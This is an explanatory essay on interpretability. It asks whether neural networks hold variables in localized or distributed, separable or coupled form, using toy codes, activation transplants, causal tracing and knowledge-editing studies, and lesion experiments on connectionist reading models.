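# Is a Model's State Localized or Distributed? Testing Whether Different Variables Share the Same Components

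## Localized, distributed, separable and coupled state

An artificial neural network that reads a story or carries out a long task has to keep track of several things at once, such as which task it is doing, who owns an object, and where that person is now. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of such networks, try to find where a network holds this information. A quantity is localized if the network holds it in a few of its parts, and distributed if it is spread across a great many. Two quantities are separable if an experimenter can change either one without affecting the other, and coupled if every available change to one disturbs the other. Neuroscientists have argued over the same distinctions in brains for much longer. The distinctions also matter in practice, because anyone who tries to correct one false fact in a language model,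 or to remove one person's phone number, is assuming that the rest of the model's information will stay intact.

The *state* of a network is the internal activity it carries forward and uses to produce later outputs. A *variable* is one quantity that matters to the task and that the state may encode, such as the owner's name.

### The parts of a network and the tools for testing them

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for each input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. A neuron is a single entry in a layer.

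Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds up a vector, a list of numbers, at each one. That running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe what one layer does to one token's vector as a plain sum:

x′ = x + A + M

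Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and x′ is the vector that leaves it. A is the contribution of attention, and M is the contribution of the MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token's vector separately. Layers only add to the vector, so what one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This matters for the dispute over facts below.

Attention moves information between tokens through many attention heads that run in parallel in each layer. A head computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. For a later token, it also computes a query vector, compares it with the earlier keys, and takes a weighted mix of the corresponding values. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the text. A recurrent network instead has a recurrent state of fixed size, and at each step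 it computes a new state from the old one and the new input. This state must therefore hold everything from earlier inputs that later outputs will need.

Researchers mainly use three tools to find variables in a model. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from the model's activations. For example, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter language model to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

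Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and the experimenter then checks what the model gets wrong. A transplant copies part of the state from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this an interchange intervention, and many others call it activation patching. If the output changes to what the donor's owner would require but the location in the answer stays the same, the transplanted part carried the owner and left the location unaffected. Stricter designs cross two transplants or look for a double dissociation, in which damage at one place impairs the owner but not the location, and damage at another does the reverse.

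### Two variables, three codes

It is easy to confuse how many parts of a model hold a variable with whether that variable can change on its own. In work on unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) separates the two questions. It distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with the knowledge that should stay, and both may affect how hard the knowledge is to remove. A toy example shows that the questions are different.

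Let a and b be two variables, each either +1 or −1. Here are three ways for a tiny network to hold them.

- The plain code, (a, b), gives each variable its own neuron.
- The rotated code, ((a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2), mixes both variables into both neurons.
- The product code, (a, b, ab), adds a third neuron that holds the product.

We can try to change a alone by copying the first entry from a donor in which both variables are −1 into a recipient in which both are +1. If this works, the resulting state encodes a = −1 and b = +1.

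| Code | Recipient | Donor | Recipient after the swap | What the result encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | a = −1, b = +1, as intended |
| Rotated | (√2, 0) | (−√2, 0) | (−√2, 0) | a = −1, b = −1: b changed too |
| Product | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | no valid combination |

In the rotated code, a and b are perfectly separable even though each neuron depends on both. An experimenter who looked only at neurons would wrongly conclude that the code couples them. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, one new axis carries only a and the other carries only b (up to a sign). After swapping the value along the a-axis and turning the axes back, the two neurons have the values (0, −√2), which is exactly the rotated code for a = −1, b = +1.

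In the product code, a and b are coupled under swaps, even though the first neuron holds only a. The three entries multiply to +1 in every valid state, but they multiply to −1 after swapping in the opposite value of a. Copying the third entry as well does not help, because the donor's product depends on the donor's b. Changing the axes does not help either. When a flips from +1 to −1, the third entry has to fall by 2 if b is +1 and rise by 2 if b is −1, and no swap along fixed directions can do both.

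If the rest of the network never uses the third neuron, the output will still be correct and nobody will notice the fault. An experimenter can also alter *a* cleanly by changing the first entry and then recalculating the third, so "coupled" always means coupled under the interventions being used.

### All four combinations occur

*Localized and separable.* The plain code is a toy example, and *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) deliberately built a full-sized one. It trained language models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The people were divided into six groups, and the data about each group could update only its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Given the map of the weights to target, a simple unlearning method erased the intended people's details and largely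 spared the others'.

*Distributed and separable.* Geiger and colleagues build a network with two hidden neurons that computes logical AND, answering "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden neurons sum to more than 1.8. If the recipient's inputs are (0, 1) and the donor's are (1, 1), copying the donor's first input value into the recipient should change the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron instead gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap gives the right answer every time. In a larger network, which judges whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, the researchers used gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks) to find a rotation under which every transplant had the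 predicted effect.

State is *localized and coupled* when a single neuron stores both variables, for example with activation 2a + b. The activation is 3, 1, −1 or −3, one value for each combination of a and b, so both variables can be recovered from it. Transplanting that neuron's activation always transfers both variables.

*Distributed and coupled.* Each of the four combinations of a and b could have its own random pattern over a thousand neurons. Any four patterns can be written as m + au + bv + abw, where m, u, v and w are fixed vectors, and when the patterns are random, the w term is about as large as the others. This is the product code again, spread across a thousand neurons. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) explain in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* that random patterns let a simple readout learn a very large number of different responses to the same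 inputs. But the readout generalizes poorly, because what it learns about a when b is +1 is little use when b is −1.

Ostojic and Fusi distinguish *geometry*, the arrangement of the activity patterns, from *modularity*, the grouping of neurons into clusters. Rotation preserves geometry but not modularity, so the plain code and the rotated code have the same geometry and differ in modularity. Brain recordings suggest that variables are often separate even when they share neurons. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews work on touch, memory and decision in which the signals occupy nearly perpendicular directions of the population's activity, while single neurons respond to mixtures of signals and don't fall into clean classes.

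A network with more variables than neurons can't give them all perpendicular directions. A code that still gives each variable its own direction is called *superposition*. For example, three variables in two neurons can have directions 120 degrees apart. When one variable is active at strength 1, a readout along either of the other two directions gives −0.5. If variables are rarely active together, a threshold that discards negative values removes this interference, so two neurons are enough for three variables. A single neuron in such a network responds to several unrelated things, and pushing the state along one direction slightly shifts the readings on the others, so separability is a matter of degree.

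### "Localized" needs a list of parts

Whether a variable is localized depends on which parts of the model are counted. In the rotated code, the variable a is localized in the rotated axes but not in the neurons. It is also trivially localized by layer, since the code has only one. The choice of parts matters in real models too. Boglioni and colleagues chose their 5 per cent of weights at random, one weight at a time, so a group's data is confined to a small fraction of the weights but spread across nearly all the layers.

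A decomposition of a network is *privileged* if there is an independent reason to prefer it, such as how the network computes. Dividing an MLP into neurons has this kind of support, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and a rotation would change the result. The case for the coordinates of the residual stream is weaker. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so (normalization steps aside) one could rotate the whole stream, counter-rotate the matrices and get the same outputs.

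Separability is also relative to a family of interventions, as the example of the invented people shows. The details to forget and the details to keep are stored in different weights by design, but AlphaEdit, an editing method that adjusts whole matrices in the early and middle layers, could not separate them. At more aggressive settings, recall of both fell almost equally. The two sets of details are therefore coupled under AlphaEdit, although a method that uses their known locations can separate them.

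Even when researchers agree on what the parts are, "the knowledge is localized" can mean at least three things. A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 distinguishes them by the evidence they need. The first is that an observer can read the information from a few units, which probes test. The second is that intervening on a few units controls the behaviour, which ablations and transplants test. The third is that changing a few weights is enough to alter the behaviour, which edits test. The best-known dispute in this area came from treating success in one sense as evidence for the other two.

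### Where does a language model keep a fact?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method they named causal tracing to find where a language model gets a factual answer, such as "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is. The method takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the experimenter records every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which disrupts the answer. In the third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores one activation to its clean value and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

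Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

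Then they tried to rewrite a fact at that spot. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. The key is the activation pattern for the subject, and an optimization finds a value that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the gap between v and what W now returns for k. This is the change that makes W′k = v while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. On a standard test the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Tracing pointed to a place and an edit at that place worked, which looks like about as good a confirmation as one could ask for.

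Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best on the facts that trace most strongly to the edited layer, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) completes correctly and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing strength and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that editing methods use, but the edits still worked.

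ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which leaves tracing little variation to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and spares neighbouring facts, and with a second model and a second dataset. Even when Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, including the noise, tracing explained about 3 per cent of the variance.

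Their explanation is that each layer adds to a running sum, the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. So the finding counts less against their account of how models recall facts than against using a trace to choose where to edit.

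That work dates from 2023 and used models that are small by present standards, but later work has mostly agreed about tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing places the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order. They found the same site as earlier work, the last token of the subject, but the best range of layers for editing overlapped with the traced range without matching it. They chose their layers by measuring the edits directly.

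Wang and Veitch tested whether a successful edit at some location shows that the location was special. A standard edit at the 16 attention heads whose probes best detected truthfulness increased the model's truthfulness far more than the same edit at random heads. But when they used an optimized edit instead, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five could each make the model about as truthful as training across all the heads did, and none of the five had a probe that detected truthfulness well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the information was located where the edit was made.

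Location can still be useful to an editor. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that edits placed by causal tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to tracing's selection of any component that affects the output, including those that merely format an answer found elsewhere. So they looked for the layers that retrieve the fact, for instance those where a probe for an athlete's sport suddenly becomes accurate. Edits confined to these layers held up better when they tested for the old fact with multiple-choice questions, and when they trained the model further to restore it.

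The models with invented people allow a sharper test, because there the location is known and nobody has to infer it. Boglioni and colleagues scored unlearning methods by how well their changes picked out the right weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfection. The best existing method scored 0.515 in their main test, although by its outputs it had forgotten nearly as well as the method with the map, which scored 0.915. After some further training on other people's details, the model unlearned with the map leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. (For phone numbers and driver's licences the two methods resisted equally well, so the advantage is not universal.)

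*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also starts from facts at known locations, in a 7-billion-parameter model, and its results are closer to those of Hase and colleagues. A locator found the storage site almost perfectly, but that site matched the better place to intervene in only 17 of 36 cases. This was because changes made through a small add-on matrix beat changes to the model's main weights in 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. Knowing the location seems to help most when the aim is to destroy a fact permanently, while the kind of intervention can matter more than location for changing what the model says.

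## What behaviour can show about where variables are held

Transplants disrupt a network less than edits to its weights do, because they insert only activity that the same network produced on another input. With two transplants and four runs, an experimenter can learn a fair amount about where two variables are held without knowing how the network encodes either one.

### Crossing two transplants

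Suppose a network reads a short story and then has to name a boat's owner and port. The owner and port are Ann and Oslo in the recipient's story, and Ben and Lima in the donor's. Two components, X and Y, such as the caches of two layers or two blocks of a recurrent state, carry information from the story to the answer. The experimenter runs the recipient's story four times: unchanged, with the donor's X swapped in, with the donor's Y swapped in, and with both. Each time, the experimenter records the owner and port the network names.

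The donor has to differ from the recipient in both variables. If the two stories had the same port, a transplant of X that changed Ann to Ben would look selective even if X also carried the port.

The untouched run gives "Ann, Oslo". The other three runs can come out in several ways.

| Donor's X | Donor's Y | Both | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Oslo | Ann, Lima | Ben, Lima | Separate components: X carries the owner and Y the port |
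| Ben, Lima | Ann, Oslo | Ben, Lima | Same component: X carries both, and they may or may not be separable inside it |
| Ann, Oslo | Ann, Oslo | Ben, Lima | Redundant copies, or a later step that needs X and Y to agree |
| Ben and Lima each somewhat likelier | Ben and Lima each somewhat likelier | Ben, Lima | Graded sharing: each component carries part of the evidence for both |
| Ann, Oslo | Ann, Oslo | Ann, Oslo | Some other part of the network carries both variables |

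A single pair of stories proves little, so the experimenter repeats the test with many names and ports and reports how often each pattern occurs. Some runs will give nonsense or an answer from neither story. This can happen because a transplant may create a combination of activity that the network never produces by itself, as the product code did in the toy example.

The choice of names also affects what the experiment can show about how X carries the owner. Suppose the recipient's story mentions Ann and then Dev, with Ann as the owner, and the donor's story mentions Carla and then Ben, with Ben as the owner. If the donor's X makes the network answer "Ben", X carried the name. If the answer is "Dev", X carried something like "the second person mentioned", and the network looked up the name elsewhere. An experimenter who used the same two names in both stories could easily miss the difference.

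The pattern in which only the joint transplant works is the hardest to interpret. Two different networks can produce it for the owner. In one, X and Y each hold a full copy of the name, and when the copies disagree, the network defaults to the more common name, Ann. In the other, the network answers "Ben" only if X and Y both signal Ben, and otherwise answers "Ann". Swapping donor and recipient doesn't distinguish them, because any disagreement between X and Y produces "Ann" in both networks.

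Ablation can distinguish the two networks if the experimenter applies it to the story in which Ben is the owner. Removing X from the network with two copies leaves one copy with nothing to contradict it, so the answer is still "Ben". Removing X from the other network changes the answer to "Ann". The experimenter should then remove both components together. If the answer is still "Ben", there is a third copy, and the original choice of X and Y was too narrow.

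### The encoding inside a component drops out

Nobody needs to know what the numbers inside X mean for any of this to work. Write x and y for the contents of the two components and F(x, y) for the output that the rest of the network computes from them. Now build a second network that stores g(x) wherever the first stores x, where g is any recoding that one can undo. Its later layers undo the recoding before they do anything else, so they compute G(u, y) = F(g⁻¹(u), y). Transplanting the donor's contents x′ into the second network gives

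G(g(x′), y) = F(g⁻¹(g(x′)), y) = F(x′, y)

which is what the same transplant gives in the first network. The same holds for Y. The recoding g could rotate the contents of X, stretch them or scramble them beyond recognition, and the table of outcomes would come out the same.

Zero ablation is less robust. In the second network it gives G(0, y) = F(g⁻¹(0), y), which is guaranteed to match F(0, y) only if g maps zero to zero, as every linear recoding does. Adding a constant is enough to break the match. For example, if a neuron stores a variable as +1 or −1, setting it to zero puts it halfway between the two values, which is a reasonable way to remove the information. If the recoding adds 1, the neuron stores 2 or 0, and setting it to zero writes in the second value instead of removing the information.

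Replacing the contents with their average over many inputs has the same effect if the contents are recoded linearly or shifted by a constant, but the effect can change if the recoding is nonlinear. Replacing them with the contents from a randomly chosen run has the same effect under every recoding, because this is a transplant with a random donor.

Another precaution is to damage the same units in more than one way. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of two language models that, when damaged, produce failures like those of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. They silenced the chosen units in one set of experiments and overwrote the units' weights with random numbers in another. Both kinds of damage produced more aphasia-like failures when applied to units linked to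 a type of aphasia than when applied to the same number of random units. The comparison with random units also matters, because removing enough of any network will make it worse at something.

The recoding argument allows a function g within X and a similar function within Y, but not a function that mixes the two, as the rotated code mixed its two neurons. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know the code inside each component to use the crossed design, but the design doesn't show that the division into X and Y is privileged. If X and Y are arbitrary halves of a layer's neurons, a different split might give a different row of the table.

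### Interaction, and the scale that it depends on

Recording only the answer loses a lot of information, because a transplant can make "Ben" much more likely while "Ann" remains the most likely answer. A better method is to measure how strongly the network favours the donor's answer, and then test whether the two transplants together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Let m be that measure, with a subscript of 1 for a transplanted component and 0 for an untouched one, X before Y. The *interaction* is

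m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

and it is zero if the effects simply add. For instance, let m be the log-odds of "Ben", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "Ben" and the only alternative is "Ann". The untouched run has log-odds of −3, and each transplant adds 2.

| | Neither | Donor's X | Donor's Y | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | about 0.24 |
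| Likelier answer | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ben | "only both together work" |

All three rows describe the same four runs. On the log-odds scale, X and Y contribute independently, so each transplant shifts the evidence by the same amount whether or not the other is made. In probabilities, they seem to strengthen each other's effects. Someone who recorded only the likelier answer would wrongly conclude that X and Y hold redundant copies, or that a later step needs both.

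The reverse also occurs. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 have no interaction, while the corresponding log-odds have one of about −0.54.

There is some reason to prefer log-odds in a language model. The model's last step computes a score for each possible next token by applying a fixed linear map to the final residual stream, and the log-odds between two tokens is the difference between their scores. If X and Y each add something to the stream that reaches the end unaltered, their effects will add in log-odds (ignoring normalization) and on hardly any other scale. But later layers usually respond to what earlier layers wrote, so additivity in log-odds has to be tested.

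Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If the donor's Y makes "Ben" more likely when X is untouched but less likely when X also comes from the donor, no increasing transformation of the scale can remove the reversal. The interactions in the table above do depend on the scale, because each transplant raises the measure on its own and raises it further after the other. In such cases, some increasing transformation will remove the interaction. A claim that two components interact therefore needs either a reversal or a justification for the scale.

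### Opposite deficits in a damaged reading network

Neuropsychologists had inferred the brain's structure from the effects of damage for more than a century before anyone could transplant an activation. When two patients show a double dissociation, each failing at the task that the other can do, the usual conclusion is that each task has its own part of the brain. One patient isn't enough, because both tasks may use the damaged part and the failed task may simply need it more. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which may stop somebody running but not walking, although walking also uses the knee. A second patient with the opposite problem seems to rule out this sort of explanation.

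Two patients with reading disorders showed opposite patterns with concrete and abstract words. PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. PW had deep dyslexia, an acquired disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and nearly always find concrete words easier. One might infer from these two patients that the brain has separate stores for concrete and abstract meanings.

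Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, built a network that shows both deficits and has no such stores. It turns spelling into meaning and then meaning into pronunciation. The part that matters here has four groups of units:

- 32 units represent the letters of a word.
- 10 intermediate units receive input from the letters and pass it on.
- 98 semantic units each stand for a feature of meaning, such as "has legs" or "has duration".
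- 10 clean-up units receive input from the semantic units and send output back to them.

A direct pathway runs from the letters through the intermediate units to the semantic units. The clean-up units form a loop with the semantic units, and over several time steps this loop pulls a roughly correct pattern of features towards the exact meaning of a known word. That meaning is an *attractor*, a stable pattern that draws nearby patterns into itself. The semantic units also have feedback connections to the intermediate units.

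The network learned 40 words in pairs that differ by one letter, each with one concrete and one abstract word, such as TART and TACT, ROPE and ROLE, or FLEA and PLEA. This kept spelling from favouring either type, and the two types were also about equally alike in pronunciation. The concrete words had richer meanings, with an average of 18.2 semantic features compared with 4.7 for the abstract words. Plaut and Shallice justified this gap by citing earlier findings that people can think of far more statements about a concrete thing than about an abstract one.

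Then they removed a random share of the connections between two groups of units and tested every word. They did this with 50 different random lesions for each location and severity. These are some of the scores, as percentages of words pronounced correctly.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate | 5% | 88.6 | 69.0 |
| Letters to intermediate | 20% | 52.7 | 25.4 |
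| Intermediate to semantic | 10% | 54.8 | 26.6 |
| Semantic to clean-up | 50% | 43.5 | 56.4 |
| Semantic to clean-up | 70% | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| Clean-up to semantic | 70% | 12.2 | 21.6 |

Damage to the direct pathway impaired performance on abstract words far more than on concrete words, as in PW. Severe damage to the clean-up loop impaired performance on concrete words more, as in CAV. Neither moderate damage to the loop nor damage to the feedback connections reliably affected one type more than the other.

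The number of features explains this result. A concrete word switches on many semantic units, which drive the clean-up units to activations near 0 or 1, so the loop can repair a faulty pattern arriving over a damaged direct pathway. An abstract word switches on few semantic units and leaves the clean-up units close to 0.5, where they have little effect. Abstract words therefore rely on the direct pathway and are impaired when it is damaged. Damage to the loop removes the support that concrete words depend on, but the network can still process many abstract words without it.

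Plaut and Shallice looked for further signs of this in the undamaged network. The clean-up activations looked as they expected. They had also predicted that, before the clean-up loop acted, abstract words would be better organized by meaning than concrete ones, but they found the opposite.

Plaut (1995) returned to this network in *Double dissociation without modularity* and drew a methodological lesson from it. The network's specialization is real, but it does not correspond to the structure in the way that the usual inference requires. No group of units is reserved for concrete words, and every word passes through the direct pathway. Concreteness is a property of the words that affects how heavily each one relies on a shared mechanism, not a variable that the network stores in one place or another.

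Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size, and the results undermine inferences from single patients. As Malharin and colleagues summarize them, damage to the direct pathway mostly produced abstract deficits and damage to the clean-up loop mostly produced concrete ones. But random damage to either place could produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite deficits might have injuries in the same place.

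Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network that had letters, semantic units and connections among the semantic units, but no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections from each copy. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the semantic units led only to deficits for concrete words.

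Their measure was the distance between the pattern of features that the network produced and the correct one, which can be larger for words with more features. If the semantic units fell silent, the distance would be about 4.2 for a word with 18 features and 2.2 for a word with five. Some of the concrete deficits may therefore arise because concrete words have more features to lose. Many of the opposite cases are also quite small differences between two impaired scores. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this complaint more generally. In a network with a single route and a single mechanism, apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who examines enough damaged networks and picks out the extremes will find a pair with opposite deficits.

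### Is it really "without modularity"?

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), disputes the word "module" more than the result, and suggests that everyone would be less confused if they stopped using it. The direct pathway and the clean-up loop are different places that do different jobs, and damage to each has the effect one would expect from its job. Bullinaria seems right, because the network is a counterexample to inferring a module for each type of word, but not to inferring two functionally different parts.

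Bullinaria's other objection is that small networks can produce misleading dissociations. In a small network, a single hidden unit can contribute more to an output than the sum of all the units' contributions, because other units cancel most of what it adds. Removing that unit makes performance swing wildly, and the swings can look like dissociations in any direction. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task and found that these oversized contributions were common in the smaller network and very rare in the larger one. In work with Nick Chater, he found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew, with items that follow a rule surviving damage better than exceptions. He estimates that avoiding the problem takes tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task.

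The network's small size probably does not explain the averages in Plaut and Shallice's table, since each is taken over 50 lesions and a clear mechanism explains them. It may well have contributed to the scatter among individual lesions, because each intermediate and clean-up layer had only 10 units.

But large distributed networks can also show double dissociations. Bullinaria reports a strong one, after damage spread over a whole network, between exceptions that were frequent in training and regular items that were rare. Frequency and regularity both protect an item, and how much each protects it depends on the kind of damage.

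The inference can also fail when a system is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system whose parts are known, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal what a system's modules are. Nick Chater concludes that researchers must judge each proposed link between a deficit and a structure individually, using other evidence as well.

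### Separate modifiability and the number of processes

Behaviour can still provide evidence that two processes are separate. The psychologist Saul Sternberg, who began using reaction times in the 1960s to divide mental work into stages, proposed a criterion he called *separate modifiability*. Two processes are separate if one can change each without changing the other. The evidence for this is that one manipulation changes only the measure of process A, and another changes only the measure of process B.

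When both processes contribute to a single measure, as they often do, the experimenter also needs to know how their contributions combine. Reaction times suit this well because the durations of successive stages add up, which gives a reason, independent of the result, to expect separate effects to add. Suppose blurring a picture slows people's responses by 50 milliseconds and an awkward arrangement of buttons slows them by 80. If the two together slow responses by 130 milliseconds, they probably affect different stages, but if the delay is 200, both probably affect at least one common stage.

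The first row of the crossed design applies separate modifiability to a network. The donor's X changes the owner but not the port, and the donor's Y changes the port but not the owner. This test also has an advantage over damaging the network. Almost any damage will lower accuracy more on a harder question, so a difference in difficulty can explain a lopsided loss. It can't easily explain why the network answers "Ben", a name from the donor's story, instead of "Ann" while still answering "Oslo", because very few changes would produce that specific result.

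"Spares" still needs a quantitative definition. If the port stays correct in nine of ten runs, that result may just reflect too few runs. Even if the port is correct in every run, its log-odds margin may have halved without changing the answer.

In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner raised a more basic difficulty for studies of damage, which is that a task is not the same as a process. One process may affect two tasks, helping both to different degrees or helping one and hindering the other. Opposite deficits can then arise from different amounts of a single process. Dunn and Kirsner therefore proposed requiring a stronger pattern, which they called a *reversed association*. Kadlec and van Rooij, who used this framework to clarify the debate, call this pattern sufficient for inferring at least two processes.

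*State-trace analysis* plots performance on one task against performance on the other, with one point for each condition. If performance on both tasks depends on a single process, and increasing that process always raises or always lowers performance on a given task, all the points must lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. Here is an invented example, with performance given as percent correct.

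| Condition | Owner | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 90 | 70 |
| Heavy damage | 20 | 50 |
| A different kind of damage | 40 | 85 |

If we compare only the first two conditions, the lightly damaged network scores higher on owners than on ports, and the heavily damaged one scores higher on ports than on owners. A single shared resource can explain this apparent double dissociation if the owner score falls faster than the port score as the resource runs out. Both scores fall together, so the points lie on a rising curve. Bullinaria calls such cases resource artefacts. When the third condition is added, the port scores, in order of owner score, are 50, 85 and 70. No curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all three points, so at least two things must vary between the conditions.

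The scores from Plaut and Shallice's network pass this test. Two of the lesions removed 5 and 20 per cent of the connections from the letters, and another removed 50 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units. When these three lesions are ordered by their concrete scores (43.5, 52.7 and 88.6), the abstract scores fall and then rise (56.4, 25.4 and 69.0). An investigator using state-trace analysis would correctly conclude that there are at least two processes, but would still have to find out that they are a direct pathway and a clean-up loop rather than separate stores for concrete and abstract words.

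The method also largely avoids the problem of scale, because stretching either axis can't turn a curve that only rises into one that bends back. Noise can still move a point slightly off the curve, so the reversal has to be larger than the error in the scores.

Knowing a model's architecture beforehand can strengthen an inference from its behaviour. Research on picture naming proposes separate stages for choosing a word and assembling its sounds, but the argument has long been circular, because the same errors both define the stages and are the main evidence that they are separate. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a model that names pictures but has no stage for assembling sounds, since its output is text. If the stages are separate in people, the pictures that the model gets wrong when damaged should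 match those on which patients make errors of word choice, but not those on which they make errors of sound.

The researchers compared the model with 88 patients on 175 pictures. Six of the eight response categories matched modestly, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two categories they had expected not to match had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. The design is clever, but half the argument depends on two categories not correlating. The six matches also include nonwords, which seem like errors of assembly and for which the researchers had made no firm prediction.

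### When removing a part changes nothing

Every method so far can miss a component that matters if another part of the network does the same work. If an experimenter ablates X and the network still names the right owner, X may still have been involved in identifying owners. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, by Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in brains, where injury to one side often has little or no effect but injury to both sides can be catastrophic, even when the total amount of damaged tissue is the same. The paper reports the same contrast in artificial networks with a distributed code, including a simple one without recurrence.

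A null result can arise in at least three ways. One is a ceiling effect. If X and Y each add 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, the intact network has log-odds of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Removing X takes away half the evidence and leaves log-odds of 3, but the probability is still 0.95, so the number of correct answers would barely change.

Another is ordinary redundancy, where a second copy was contributing all along. The third is *self-repair*, where a component that contributed little before the ablation contributes more after it. This can happen in a transformer because heads in later layers take their input from the residual stream and respond differently when an earlier head's contribution is missing. Normalization can add to the effect, because the network rescales the stream to a standard size before the final readout, so removing one large contribution increases the influence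 of the rest.

Suppose the intact network favours the right answer with log-odds of 3. Head 1 contributes 2 of this, and head 2, a later head, contributes nothing. When the experimenter ablates head 1, head 2 starts to contribute 1.5.

| | Neither ablated | Head 1 ablated | Head 2 ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the right answer | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

Ablating head 1 alone lowers the log-odds by 0.5, and ablating head 2 alone does not change them. Ablating both lowers them by 2. The interaction is 1 − 2.5 − 3 + 3 = −1.5, and its size is exactly the amount that head 2 restored when only head 1 was ablated. The experimenter can confirm this by ablating head 1 while holding head 2 at its output from the intact run. If the log-odds then drop by 2 instead of 0.5, head 2's change in output had made up the other 1.5.

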